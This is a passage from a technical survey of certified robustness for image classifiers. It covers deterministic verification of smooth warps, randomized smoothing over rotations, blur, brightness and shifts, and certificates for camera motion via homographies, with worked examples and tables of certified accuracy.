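The planes improve the bound only when combined with the smoothness constraints. In a free warp, each pixel has its own displacement, and minimising over these displacements independently gives a bound no better than the separate ranges do. A rotation doesn't need such constraints because a single angle moves every pixel, so linear bounds in that angle already link the pixels.

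### Two pixels worked through

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sees two pixels, p = 0 and q = 0.5. With δ = 0.5 in the l_∞ norm, p can range from 0 to 0.25 and q from 0.25 to 0.75. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(2p − q + 0.25) and h₂ = ReLU(q − p + 0.125).

The correct label's score is h₂ − h₁ and the wrong label's score is −2h₁, so the margin is h₁ + h₂. Interval bounds on the two scores allow a margin as low as −0.375. Linear bounds give h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ q − p + 0.125, so the margin is at least 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.125, which certifies the network.

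Now suppose that h₂ has −0.125 in place of 0.125 and that γ is 0.25. The planes give p ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and q ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w, where v and w are the horizontal displacements of p and q.

1. With the pixel ranges alone, the margin is at least 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.125 = −0.125, and the proof fails.
2. With the planes, the margin is at least 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v. At v = 0.5 and w = −0.5 this is again −0.125.
3. The smoothness bound requires w − v ≥ −0.25. Rewriting the expression as 0.25 + 0.25w + 0.25(w − v) gives at least 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625, and the proof succeeds.

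The failing case combined displacements that differ by 1, four times what γ permits.

An exact verifier wouldn't have needed the smoothness bound. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so h₁ + h₂ is at least (2p − q + 0.25) + (q − p − 0.125) = p + 0.125, which is at least 0.125 everywhere in the box. In this example, the bound compensates for a loose relaxation and doesn't exclude any warp that fools the network. In a real experiment, a higher certification rate can come from compensating for a loose relaxation or from excluding warps that fool the network.

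### Certified rates on digits and photographs

Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, limiting each run of the mixed-integer solver to five minutes. One small MNIST network was trained adversarially against warps with δ = 0.5. The other networks in the table were trained against l_∞ noise with DiffAI, a certified training method. The *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, a tool from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab that implements the certification method, lists about 3,600 neurons for the small MNIST architecture, 48,000 for the large one, and 4,900 and 7,100 for the two CIFAR-10 architectures. The table shows the percentage of images certified at δ = 0.4 in the l_∞ norm.

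| Network | Verifier | No limit on γ | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST small, trained on warps | DeepPoly | 6 | 40 | 75 | 77 |
| | Exact | 89 | 91 | 98 | 99 |
| MNIST small, DiffAI | DeepPoly | 74 | 75 | 77 | 77 |
| | Exact | 76 | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| MNIST large, DiffAI | DeepPoly | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| | Exact | 84 | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10 small, DiffAI | DeepPoly | 31 | 32 | 35 | 37 |
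| | Exact | 38 | 46 | 67 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10 medium, DiffAI | DeepPoly | 36 | 37 | 43 | 43 |
| | Exact | 42 | 51 | 57 | 58 |

The rise from 6% to 77% in the first row is the paper's most striking result, but the 77% applies to a much smaller set of warps. At γ = 0.001, displacements at opposite corners of a digit can differ by only 0.054 pixels in each coordinate, so the warps are nearly uniform shifts of up to 0.4 pixels. (Strictly applied, the rule against drawing on points outside the image would limit each displacement component to 0.027 pixels at γ = 0.001. The printed linear program omits this rule, so the proofs do cover the shifts for digits with black borders.) For translation alone, DeepG had certified the same percentage of digits on a different network for shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction.

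The 6% also reflects the limits of DeepPoly more than those of the network. With no limit on γ, the exact verifier certified 89% of the images on the same network, and those certificates also cover every smoother warp. It took 49 seconds per image on average, compared with 12 seconds for DeepPoly at γ = 0.001. A third verifier, which bounds small groups of neurons jointly, certified only 24% without a smoothness limit and 51% at γ = 0.1, and took 176 and 285 seconds respectively.

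For the small DiffAI network on MNIST, the gain has a different cause. With no limit on γ, the exact verifier averaged 1.7 seconds per image, so none of the 100 images can have reached the five-minute limit. Because the box is exact for greyscale images, some warp must cause a misclassification on each of the 24% of images that the verifier failed to certify. At γ = 0.01 the certified rate was 92%, so at least 16% of the images can be misclassified under rough warps but not under smooth ones.

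The share of images certified also depends on the displacement norm. On the same network with δ = 0.5 and no smoothness limit, the exact verifier certified 79% of images for the l_1 diamond, 74% for the l_2 disc and 50% for the l_∞ square. At δ = 0.9 these rates fell to 21%, 13% and 5%. The l_1 runs at δ = 0.9 averaged 5.6 seconds, so at most one could have timed out, and the network is vulnerable on nearly all the images that were not certified. A better verifier therefore could not certify many more images on this network without a smoothness bound.

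All of these rates appear to be percentages of correctly classified images. ERAN skips misclassified images, and the small CIFAR-10 network could hardly be certified on 69% of all images when it classifies only 42.6% correctly. Multiplying 69% by 42.6% gives a certified accuracy of about 29%. For the first MNIST network, which is 97.5% accurate, the same calculation reduces DeepPoly's 77% to about 75%.

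The largest network was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 108,000 neurons, trained with an earlier certified defence. For this network, Ruoss and colleagues raised the solver's time limit to ten minutes.

| Verifier, δ = 0.4 | Certified, no limit on γ | Certified, γ = 0.1 | Seconds, no limit on γ | Seconds, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 72% | 76% | 77 | 394 |
| Exact | 87% | 89% | 446 | 1,168 |

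Adding the smoothness constraints gained two to four percentage points and multiplied the running time by 2.6 to 5.1. The network's ordinary accuracy was only 27.7%, so even the 89% corresponds to a certified accuracy of about 25%.

### Small displacements and larger images

All of the smoothness results use a δ between 0.3 and 0.5. The certified warps are much smaller than those in Alaifari and colleagues' attack on ordinary MNIST networks, which needed displacements of more than one pixel on average, or in Ruoss and colleagues' own example of a smooth adversarial warp, which uses δ = 3 and γ = 0.25.

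Even small rotations exceed these limits. Because a rotation moves the corners farthest, δ = 0.5 in the l_∞ norm allows a rotation of only about 2° for a 28 × 28 digit and a quarter of a degree for a 224 × 224 photograph. Ruoss and colleagues suggest using their pixel ranges as the input to DeepG, which would certify a small warp followed by a rotation, but they report no experiment.

Image size is less of an obstacle to computing the bounds. The pixel ranges took at most 0.02 seconds per image, even on ImageNet. The planes took 1.63 seconds for a digit, 5.03 for a CIFAR-10 image and 236 for an ImageNet image, without parallel computation. However, Ruoss and colleagues certified no ImageNet network, because ordinary networks were not provably robust and adversarially trained ones had very low accuracy.

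The smoothness constraints also add a numerical weakness. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab says ERAN's analyses are sound under floating-point rounding except where they call a linear or mixed-integer solver. Enforcing the smoothness bound γ requires such a solver, so these certificates presumably lack that guarantee.

### The search for a successor

No later paper appears to have deterministically certified free warps at larger displacements or on larger networks. The 2026 verifiers of Cohen and colleagues and Durand and colleagues still handle transformations described by a few parameters.

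None seems to have addressed diffeomorphic warps, which are smooth warps with a smooth inverse, as a separate class either. The 2021 method already covers part of that class. If γ is below ½, two different pixels can't draw on the same source point. Suppose they are k pixels apart in the coordinate where they differ more. A path between them takes at most 2k steps, so their displacements differ by at most 2kγ in that coordinate, which is less than the k needed to make the source points coincide. Every warp certified at γ = 0.1 or below therefore has no folds at the pixel grid. *Certified folding-free deformable image registration* (2026) uses "certified" in a different sense. It proves that a particular warp used to align two medical scans doesn't fold, and makes no claim about a classifier's answer.

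*A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2015) proves that a warp moves a network's internal features by at most a constant times the warp's largest displacement. The result holds for feature extractors that never increase the l_2 distance between two inputs, images without detail finer than a fixed scale, and warps that vary slowly enough. Turning this bound into a certificate would require a classifier with a known margin in feature space. The proof also relies on the l_2 distance between the original and warped images, so the bound becomes weaker as the images contain finer detail.

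Other deterministic methods change the threat model. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) measures how much the estimated motion between video frames can change before a network's prediction changes. Ruoss and colleagues point out that the method checks only a finite set of grid points.

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, put a generative model, which turns a list of numbers into an image, in front of the classifier. They arrange the model so that a change such as closing a person's eyes corresponds to moving along a straight segment in the space of those numbers. A complete verifier can then check the whole segment, even though nobody has a formula for the change in pixels. The certificate covers only the images the model generates along the segment, not arbitrary pixel displacements.

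Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021) argue in *DeformRS* that earlier methods were limited to small networks because they relied on linear or integer programs, and they instead apply randomized smoothing to vector fields. Their criticism applies to the smoothness constraints and the exact verifier. The pixel ranges can be computed without such programs, and any verifier that accepts a box can use them, including fast interval propagation on a network trained for it.

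## Randomized smoothing over transformation parameters

Adding Gaussian noise to pixels certifies robustness within an l_2 ball, but even a small rotation usually moves an image far outside that ball. Several groups have therefore randomised the transformation instead. If a classifier votes over copies of the image rotated by random angles, its certified radius is measured in degrees. Random shifts give a radius in pixels, and random blurring gives one in blur width.

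### A radius in degrees

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the basic certificate. Write T_β(x) for the picture x transformed with parameter β, such as an angle. The smoothed classifier draws β from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, runs the base classifier on T_β(x), and returns the most frequent label. The proof requires that parameters add up when the transformation is applied twice:

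T_β(T_γ(x)) = T_{β+γ}(x) for all β and γ.

For a fixed image x, let h(κ) be the base classifier's output on T_κ(x). For rotations, h takes a single number as input. The smoothed classifier takes its vote over h(β) on the original image. If an attacker first transforms the image by γ, the base classifier receives T_β(T_γ(x)) = T_{β+γ}(x), and the vote is over h(γ + β). The attack therefore only shifts the input of h from 0 to γ. The Gaussian certificate for l_2 balls applies to any classifier, including h, so the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same as long as ‖γ‖ is below the usual radius, (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), with σ now in the units of the parameter.

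With σ = 30°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 38°. The formula does not depend on the image's size or on how much its pixel values change.

### Blur, brightness and shifts

Li and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't require the parameters to add up exactly. It covers resolvable transformations, where two applications in a row equal one application with some other parameter. That parameter must depend smoothly and reversibly on the second of the two original parameters. An attack changes the distribution of parameters. In the worst case, the base classifier returns the top label exactly where the attack reduces the probability density by the largest factor. The certificate holds if the top label would still win in that case.

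Gaussian blur shows how the choice of noise matters. Blurring with variance α and then with variance β equals blurring once with variance α + β. No blur has a negative variance, so the noise need not take negative values either, and Li and colleagues draw it from an exponential distribution with mean m. An attack that blurs by α raises every draw by α. Values below α no longer occur, and the density above α grows by the factor e^(α/m). At worst, all the wrong answers lie above α, so their share grows from 1 − p to (1 − p)e^(α/m). The top label keeps its majority as long as

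α < m × ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

With m = 10 and p = 0.99, this allows a variance of up to 39, while the formula for Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 23. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 51.6% of photographs against every blur with a variance up to 36 (a standard deviation of six pixels). An undefended network classified 8.2% correctly under their strongest blurring attack.

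Taking logarithms can often turn parameters that multiply into parameters that add. Fischer and colleagues do this for audio volume by measuring it in decibels. Li and colleagues do it for contrast, writing a joint change in brightness and contrast as e^k(x + b). Applying an attack (k, b) and then noise (κ, β) gives total contrast k + κ and total brightness b + e^(−k)β. The contrast parameters add, but the attack also scales the brightness noise by e^(−k). Li and colleagues therefore bound how much this scaling can lower the top label's share of the vote. For changes of up to 40% in both brightness and contrast, they certified 61.4% of ImageNet photographs.

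This guarantee doesn't cover clipping, the step that keeps pixel values between black and white. With clipping, brightening an image and then darkening it by the same amount doesn't restore the pixels that reached white, so the transformation is no longer resolvable. Mohapatra and colleagues' extra network layers did include clipping, so the two sets of brightness and contrast results apply to different threat models.

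For shifts by whole pixels, Li and colleagues certified 50.0% of ImageNet photographs at distances of up to 100 pixels, using noise with a standard deviation of 30 pixels. With a standard deviation of 20 pixels, they certified none at that distance, because the largest Gaussian radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples is about 3.8σ, or 76 pixels in this case.

Their treatment of the border is questionable, however. They fill the gap left by a shift with a reflection of the picture and state that two such shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum. But if a row of three pixels has values a, b and c, shifting it one pixel to the right pushes c off the edge, and shifting it back can't recover c from a reflection of what is left. The property does hold exactly if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other, or if the picture has a blank border wide enough that only blank pixels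 are lost.

### Why rotation breaks the proof

In a continuous image, two successive rotations are equivalent to one rotation by the sum of their angles. This fails on a pixel grid because each rotation resamples the picture with bilinear interpolation, which blurs it a little more. If we rotate the five-by-five picture of a white bar anticlockwise by 10° and then back again, the total angle is zero, but the pixel just above the centre drops from 1 to 0.83 after the first rotation and to 0.72 after the second.

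The smoothed classifier rotates every image it receives. If an attacker has already rotated the image, the base classifier receives copies that have been interpolated twice, while the votes that established p_A came from copies interpolated only once. Scaling and shifts by fractions of a pixel cause the same mismatch.

Fischer and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring this. Random rotation still worked well as a practical defence. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 26% accuracy when an attacker could choose the worst of 100 random rotations within 30°, and smoothing raised this to 85%. But the radii from the formula weren't reliable. For 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 pictures, random sampling found a rotation inside the computed radius that changed the answer. Blackening everything outside a central circle and retraining the network reduced this to 10 pictures. When Fischer and colleagues then replaced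 each pair of rotations with a single rotation of the original by the combined angle, there were no violations. On MNIST, they had found none even without these changes.

### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

Their repair is to make the base classifier insensitive to the interpolation error, which they define as

T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x).

Suppose the l_2 norm of this difference never exceeds E, and the base classifier provably gives the same answer on every image within distance E of T_{β+γ}(x). The classifier then gives the same answer whether the image is rotated twice or once by the total angle. Its answers therefore satisfy the composition rule even though the images don't, so the proof still holds.

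To get such a base classifier, Fischer and colleagues smooth an ordinary network with Gaussian pixel noise, which produces two layers of voting. The outer layer draws random angles, and for each angle the inner layer draws thousands of noisy copies to certify an l_2 radius of at least E. In their MNIST tests, E was 0.45 and the pixel noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, so at least 96% of the inner vote had to favour one label. Certifying one digit took 200 angles with 10,000 copies each, or two million passes through the network. One CIFAR-10 picture took 750,000 passes and about 90 seconds.

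The bound E may also fail for a small fraction ρ of the random angles. The proof allows for this by subtracting ρ from p_A and adding it to p_B. To keep E small, the classifier slightly blurs each image and blackens the area outside a central circle before classifying it.

### What the bound on the error guarantees

With l_p noise, a defender can certify the received image. If every image within distance r of it has the same label, and the attacker moved the original by less than r, the original has that label too. Rotation lacks this symmetry because no further rotation of the received image restores the original exactly, so certifying those rotations doesn't cover the original. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on which images the bound E covers, and Fischer and colleagues try three options.

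The first method estimates E on training images, then checks on 1,000 sampled images how often the bound holds. For each image, it draws 8,000 random angles β and uses interval arithmetic to cover every attack angle γ at once. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bounds held for at least 99% of images. A defender can then certify a received image without seeing the original, but the certificate depends on the original being an image for which the bound holds.

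In the second, they compute E separately for each clean test image. This gives a tighter bound and proves that rotating that image won't change the prediction. DeepG and the other deterministic verifiers give the same kind of guarantee. This kind of guarantee yields a certified accuracy for a test set, which should carry over to new images from the same source, but it can't certify a new image that may already have been rotated.

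The third option certifies the received picture itself, without assuming that its original was typical. The defender works backwards to a set of pictures that must contain the original. Suppose a received pixel has the value 0.9 and is a weighted average of four original pixels, one of which has a weight of 60%. The other three can contribute at most 0.4, so that pixel must be at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Each received pixel adds similar constraints, and repeating the calculation with the narrowed ranges tightens them. Some attack angles are impossible because no original fits them. E must then hold for every picture that remains.

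| Images for which E holds | Test | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of all images | MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 85% |
| | CIFAR-10, up to 10° | 28% |
| | CIFAR-10, up to 30° | 19% |
| The given clean image | MNIST, up to 30° | 90% |
| | CIFAR-10, up to 10° | 37% |
| | CIFAR-10, up to 30° | 22% |
| Every possible original of the received picture | MNIST, up to 10° | 81% |
| | MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel each way | 59% |

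Each certificate holds with 99% confidence. The last two rows give shares of attacked images. Each original digit has three attacked images, with 1,000 original digits for rotation and 100 for shifts. These corrected figures replace those in the conference version, after Li and colleagues pointed out a bug in the code.

The CIFAR-10 figures are low partly because the network had to tolerate both rotations and heavy pixel noise. The network used in the first option classified only 56% of clean images correctly.

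On ImageNet, covering every attack angle with interval arithmetic took too long, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error over ten random angles instead. They acknowledge that the result formally holds only against attacks that try random angles. The 16% they report for rotations of up to 30°, using a separate E for each image, is therefore not a worst-case certificate. Working backwards to the original image fails on ImageNet because the ranges for the original pixels stay so wide that E is around 40, while the method can handle at most about 2.

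### Certifying sampled angles

For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues drop random angles and return to Gaussian pixel noise. Their method, TSS, takes the curve that the rotated versions of a picture form in the space of all images and covers it with l_2 balls:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles in the range and rotate the original picture to each.
2. At each angle, use ordinary randomized smoothing to certify an l_2 radius, and let R be the smallest of these radii.
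3. Find a number M such that every rotated picture in the range is within l_2 distance M of a sampled one.
4. Certify the whole range if all the samples have the same label and M is less than R.

For example, if σ is 0.5 and the top label gets at least 90% of the vote at every sampled angle, R is 0.64. The proof succeeds if the angles are close enough together to keep M below 0.64. No step rotates a picture twice, so the proof doesn't need the composition rule. Li and colleagues also call M a bound on the interpolation error, but it measures the distance between pictures at neighbouring angles, which is not what Fischer and colleagues bound.

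Sampling alone can't prove step 3, so the proof, like DeepG's, relies on a slope limit, here a limit L on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. Between each pair of neighbouring sampled angles, TSS computes the squared distance at a second, finer set of angles. It then adds an allowance equal to L times the gap between the fine angles. To find L, TSS multiplies twice each pixel's distance from the centre by the largest brightness and the largest brightness difference in the small area that the pixel's source point sweeps. It then adds up these products over all pixels. Pictures with strong contrast far from the centre therefore need more angles.

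The two levels save much computation because only the N coarse angles require votes from the network. In one CIFAR-10 setting, N was 556, with 200 fine angles for each gap. A single level would have required votes at more than 100,000 angles. Computing M took less than two seconds per picture, and the result can be reused for any network. TSS also stops sampling at an angle once the radius there provably exceeds M, and rejects the picture as soon as one angle fails.

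| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 97.4% (50°) | 70.6% (10°), 63.6% (30°) | 30.4% (30°) |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 97.2% | 58.8% | 26.4% |
| Rotation, brightness change and l_2 noise of 0.05 | 96.6% (50°) | 64.2% (10°), 55.2% (30°) | 26.6% (30°) |

Li and colleagues tested 500 images per dataset, with up to 10,000 noisy copies at each angle and a stated error probability of 0.1%. The 30.4% on ImageNet represents 152 of the 500 photographs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 35% for the whole test set. This was the first worst-case certificate for rotation on full-size ImageNet photographs. Certifying each photograph took about 200 to 2,000 seconds.

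The smoothing needed for the proof reduces accuracy on unrotated images. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was right on 46.2% of unrotated photographs, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. Under the strongest rotation attack that Li and colleagues tried, the smoothed classifier was 37.8% accurate and the undefended network 37.0%. Smoothing therefore provided a proof but hardly any gain in measured robustness to rotation. On CIFAR-10, it provided both a proof and a large gain. Under attack with rotations of up to 30°, the smoothed classifier was 69.4% accurate, compared with 21.4% for the undefended network.

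The amount of pixel noise has to suit the task. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 55.6% ordinary accuracy but certified only 9.8% of photographs, because the l_2 radii were too small to cover the gaps between angles. With σ = 1, the radii were larger and the certified share was 20.0%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 32.2%.

### Noise on the coordinates

DeformRS, by Alfarra and colleagues, also uses random transformations but allows many more kinds. One version adds noise to a vector field, so that each pixel takes its value from a randomly displaced point. The other adds noise to the parameters of a transformation. These can be a single rotation angle or the six numbers of a general affine map, which covers any mix of rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting. They can also be the low-frequency coefficients of a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which define a smooth warp as a sum of a few broad waves.

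If p stands for the pixel coordinates, ψ for the attacker's displacements and ε for the noise, the base classifier sees

I(x, p + ψ + ε),

which interpolates the original picture x once. The attacker's displacements and the noise add up before any interpolation takes place. The composition rule therefore holds by construction, and the usual smoothing theorem gives a radius for ψ, or for the parameters that generate it.

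A classifier that receives a warped picture can't carry out this calculation, because it has neither x nor ψ. It can only warp the received picture again, which reintroduces the second interpolation. The theorem compares the predictions at displacements zero and ψ, both computed from the original picture. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that this is a more relaxed guarantee than certifying the prediction on the deformed picture. They argue that it suits simulators and generative models, where an attacker controls the parameters and the system then generates the picture.

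Fischer and colleagues' experiment with the blackened border indicates how much this matters in practice. They found no violations when they computed each copy from the original with the combined angle, as DeformRS assumes, but rotating the received picture produced violations for 10 of the 30 CIFAR-10 pictures. For pictures that an attacker has already rotated, a DeformRS radius is no better justified than the radii that failed in that experiment.

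Better interpolation wouldn't close the gap for most of the other transformations. Enlarging a picture by 20% twice enlarges it by 44%, but DeformRS adds the scaling factors, which gives 40%. Affine maps combine by matrix multiplication, so their parameters don't add up either. When one free warp follows another, the second changes which part of the first applies to each pixel. Rotations about a fixed centre and pure shifts are the exceptions, since their parameters add up apart from errors due to interpolation and the border.

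For angles, Alfarra and colleagues use uniform noise between −λ and λ, which certifies a radius of λ(p_A − p_B). With 100,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001, the best certified accuracy for rotations was 96.9% on MNIST at 30°, 91.8% on CIFAR-10 at 10° and 39.0% on ImageNet at 10°. One row of their detailed ImageNet results lists 17% of photographs as certified at 180° with λ = 90°, which can't be right as printed because the formula can't give a radius above λ. The 39.0% comes from a different row.

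A network trained on random affine maps can also be certified against combinations of rotation, scaling and translation. The certificate covers a ball in the six affine parameters, with coordinates scaled to run from −1 to 1 across the image. Covering rotations of up to 10°, scaling of up to 20% and shifts of about five pixels together requires a radius of 0.503. DeformRS certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius. For DCT warps with eight coefficients, it certified about 80% of them at radius 0.2, although that radius is hard to interpret visually.

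The vector-field version certified 90% of MNIST digits and 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2 pixels. This radius limits the l_2 norm of the whole field, so four pixels can move by one pixel each, or a single pixel by two. Shifting an entire digit by one pixel gives a field of norm 28, so the certificate covers whole-digit shifts of only about 0.07 pixels. Ruoss and colleagues' deterministic certificates let every pixel move at once by up to 0.4 pixels, so neither method's set of certified deformations contains the other's. Alfarra and colleagues say that the certified fields are generally imperceptible and attribute this to the large number of dimensions.

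### Learning the transformation

Some common changes have no convenient formula, and their parameters don't combine neatly. Examples are zoom blur, defocus blur and pixelation, which lowers the resolution of a picture. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a network to imitate the transformation and base the proof on that surrogate. It has the form

surrogate(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

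F₁ encodes the parameter θ, such as blur severity, and F₂ encodes the image. H turns the sum of the two codes into an image.

This structure makes it possible to measure how far the transformation is from being resolvable. Suppose F₁ is linear, and encoding a picture already blurred by ξ always gave F₂(x) + F₁(ξ). Blurring it again by θ would add F₁(θ), and the result would equal a single blur of θ + ξ. A real transformation misses this ideal, and a matrix D records by how much. It is the difference between how the code of the blurred picture changes with ξ and how F₁ says it should change. Hao and colleagues cover the difference with a second source of noise, which they add to the codes. The radius becomes

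R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/(2M*), with M* = the maximum over ξ of √(1/σ₁² + ‖D‖²/σ₂²),

where σ₁ is the noise on the parameter and σ₂ the noise on the codes. If D is zero, this is the ordinary Gaussian formula. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and a largest ‖D‖ of 0.2, M* is 2.83. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.45. As in Fischer and colleagues' method, additional noise absorbs whatever violates the composition rule, but here it acts inside the surrogate and not on the pixels.

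The attacker uses the real transformation, though, and the surrogate only approximates it. Hao and colleagues prove that if the two outputs always differ by less than a small ε in l_2 norm, the radius for the real transformation is more than

R × (1 − Aε).

The factor A depends on how steep the surrogate's layers are and doesn't depend on the classifier. If Aε is 0.1, the radius shrinks by at most a tenth.

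The guarantee is only as reliable as the values of ε and M*. The error bound ε must hold at every permitted severity, which a good average fit doesn't establish. M* is a maximum over a continuous range and involves the derivatives of a deep network. A search or a finite sample can miss the true maximum of either quantity, which would make the reported radius too large. TSS avoids this problem for rotation because the rotation formula is known, so Li and colleagues can prove a limit on how fast the image changes between samples.

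After correcting for ε, Hao and colleagues reported the following certified accuracies for transformations that no earlier method in their comparison could handle.

| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
| Defocus blur | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Zoom blur | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Pixelation | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% |

An attack that searched for the worst severity of defocus blur reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 25.5%, half a point above the certified figure, so a better proof could have certified few additional images on that network. The gap was larger for rotational blur, with 45.0% accuracy under attack and 39.7% certified. The surrogate loses some precision on transformations that do have a formula. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 65.6% of images, five points below TSS.

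### Which results can be compared

All four methods cover both rotations and shifts. The rotation results are easier to compare.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10° | CIFAR-10, 30° | ImageNet, 30° | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues, clean-image bound | 37% | 22% | 16%, random attacks only | The rotated picture |
| TSS | 70.6% | 63.6% | 30.4% | The rotated picture |
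| GSmooth | 65.6% | – | – | The rotated picture |
| DeformRS | 91.8% | 88.8% | 34.8% | The angle, before the picture is drawn |

The CIFAR-10 figures in the first three rows are for roughly the same threat model, apart from details such as masking. DeformRS has the highest numbers because it proves something easier. Its paper compares its 39% on ImageNet at 10° with 33% for TSS, but states that the two threat models aren't directly comparable.

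Two other comparisons in that paper need correcting. It compares its 91.8% on CIFAR-10 with 87.8% for DeepG, but DeepG's figure is a percentage of only the correctly classified images. Li and colleagues list DeepG's certified accuracy for this test as 62.5%. The figures it quotes for Fischer and colleagues, such as 17.25% on ImageNet at 1.86°, also don't match their corrected results.

For small rotations of small images, smoothing has little advantage over the deterministic verifiers. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, TSS certified 70.6% of 500 images, taking up to about 200 seconds each. Yang and colleagues' specially trained network reached 63.2% on all 10,000 test images, in about half a second each and without any sampling error. The advantage of smoothing is clearer for wider ranges of angles. For rotations of up to 30°, TSS certified 63.6%, while DeepG certified 10.6% when Li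 and colleagues ran it with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Results for shifts are even harder to compare. Li and colleagues allow whole-pixel shifts with reflected borders. Fischer and colleagues allow fractional shifts with bilinear interpolation, and certified 82% of MNIST digits at a distance of 2 pixels. DeformRS certified 99.2% at 5 pixels, but it computes every shifted copy from the original digit.

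## Certificates for camera motion and three-dimensional objects

Rotations, shears and free warps rearrange the content of a single image. Moving the camera produces a new image, and the original may not contain enough information to predict it. Certificates for camera motion therefore need some knowledge of the scene, such as that it is flat or where its surfaces lie.

### Why depth matters

In the pinhole model, the standard idealisation of a camera, a point X metres to the right of the lens and Z metres in front of it appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves t metres to the right, the point shifts ft/Z pixels to the left. With f = 500, moving the camera by 10 cm shifts a post 2 m away by 25 pixels and a wall 10 m away by 5. A strip of wall 20 pixels wide comes into view on one side of the post, and an equally wide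 strip disappears on the other.

An affine map, such as a rotation, shear or scaling, uses the same linear formula everywhere in the picture, so it can't move the post by 25 pixels and the wall right beside it by 5. It also can't fill in the newly visible strip, because the old picture doesn't contain it.

### When one picture determines the other

In two special cases, a formula does link the two views. The formula is a homography, which sends the point (u₀, v₀) of one picture to the point (u, v) of the other:

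u = (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃)/(h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃)

v = (h₂₁u₀ + h₂₂v₀ + h₂₃)/(h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃)

If h₃₁ and h₃₂ are zero, the denominator is constant and the map is affine. Otherwise the denominator varies across the image, so parallel lines can converge.

One case is a flat scene, such as a traffic sign or a road marking, with nothing in front of it. The other is a camera that turns without changing position, which works for any scene because turning alone never uncovers a hidden surface. Both follow from the matrix of the nine constants,

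H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹,

where R is the camera's rotation, t its displacement, n the direction perpendicular to the flat surface and d the distance to that surface. K contains the focal length and the image centre. If t is zero, n and d drop out and the scene's shape no longer matters.

If a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels turns sideways by 5°, the pixel at the centre of the new image takes its value from a point 8.7 pixels away in the old one. For pixels 50 to the left and right of the centre, the distances are 10.5 and 11.4 pixels. An affine map would make the central distance the average of the other two, about 11 pixels rather than 8.7.

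### Lipschitz bounds for homographies

Durand and colleagues use homographies to extend the deterministic proofs for rotation and shearing to changes of perspective. They enclose each pixel's value between piecewise-linear bounds, as earlier work did for flat rotation. They again have to limit how steeply that value can change, which is harder here because the homography's denominator varies. For sideways turns, they prove that the source point moves fastest at one of at most three angles, each with a simple formula. The denominator reaches zero only at turns of 72° or more, far outside the tested range.

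The slope limit is also easy to get wrong, and a limit that is too low can make a bound unsound. According to the paper's errata, the code for these bounds had omitted a term from the limit, which the team has since restored.

The experiments used 100 images from each of three datasets, networks from the verification competition, and an exact mixed-integer verifier. In the table of main results below, the second column follows from the printed formulas. For translations, these formulas treat the picture as flat ground in front of a level camera.

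| Camera motion | Effect on the picture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | Flat rotation | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | Perspective | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | Perspective | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | Perspective | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | Shear | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | Vertical scaling | 53% | 24% | 0% |

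Roll turns the camera about its line of sight, pitch tilts it up or down, and yaw turns it left or right. Roll rotates the image without changing perspective, and earlier verifiers could already handle such flat rotation. The CIFAR-10 network reached 69% for roll but at most 21% for the three motions that change perspective.

On the traffic-sign network, 178 of the 600 checks timed out. In the others, the verifier found an image within the pixel bounds that changed the network's output, though perhaps no camera motion can produce that image. Durand and colleagues note that such networks are fragile even under l_p attacks. Replacing the black padding with a reflection of the image made no difference.

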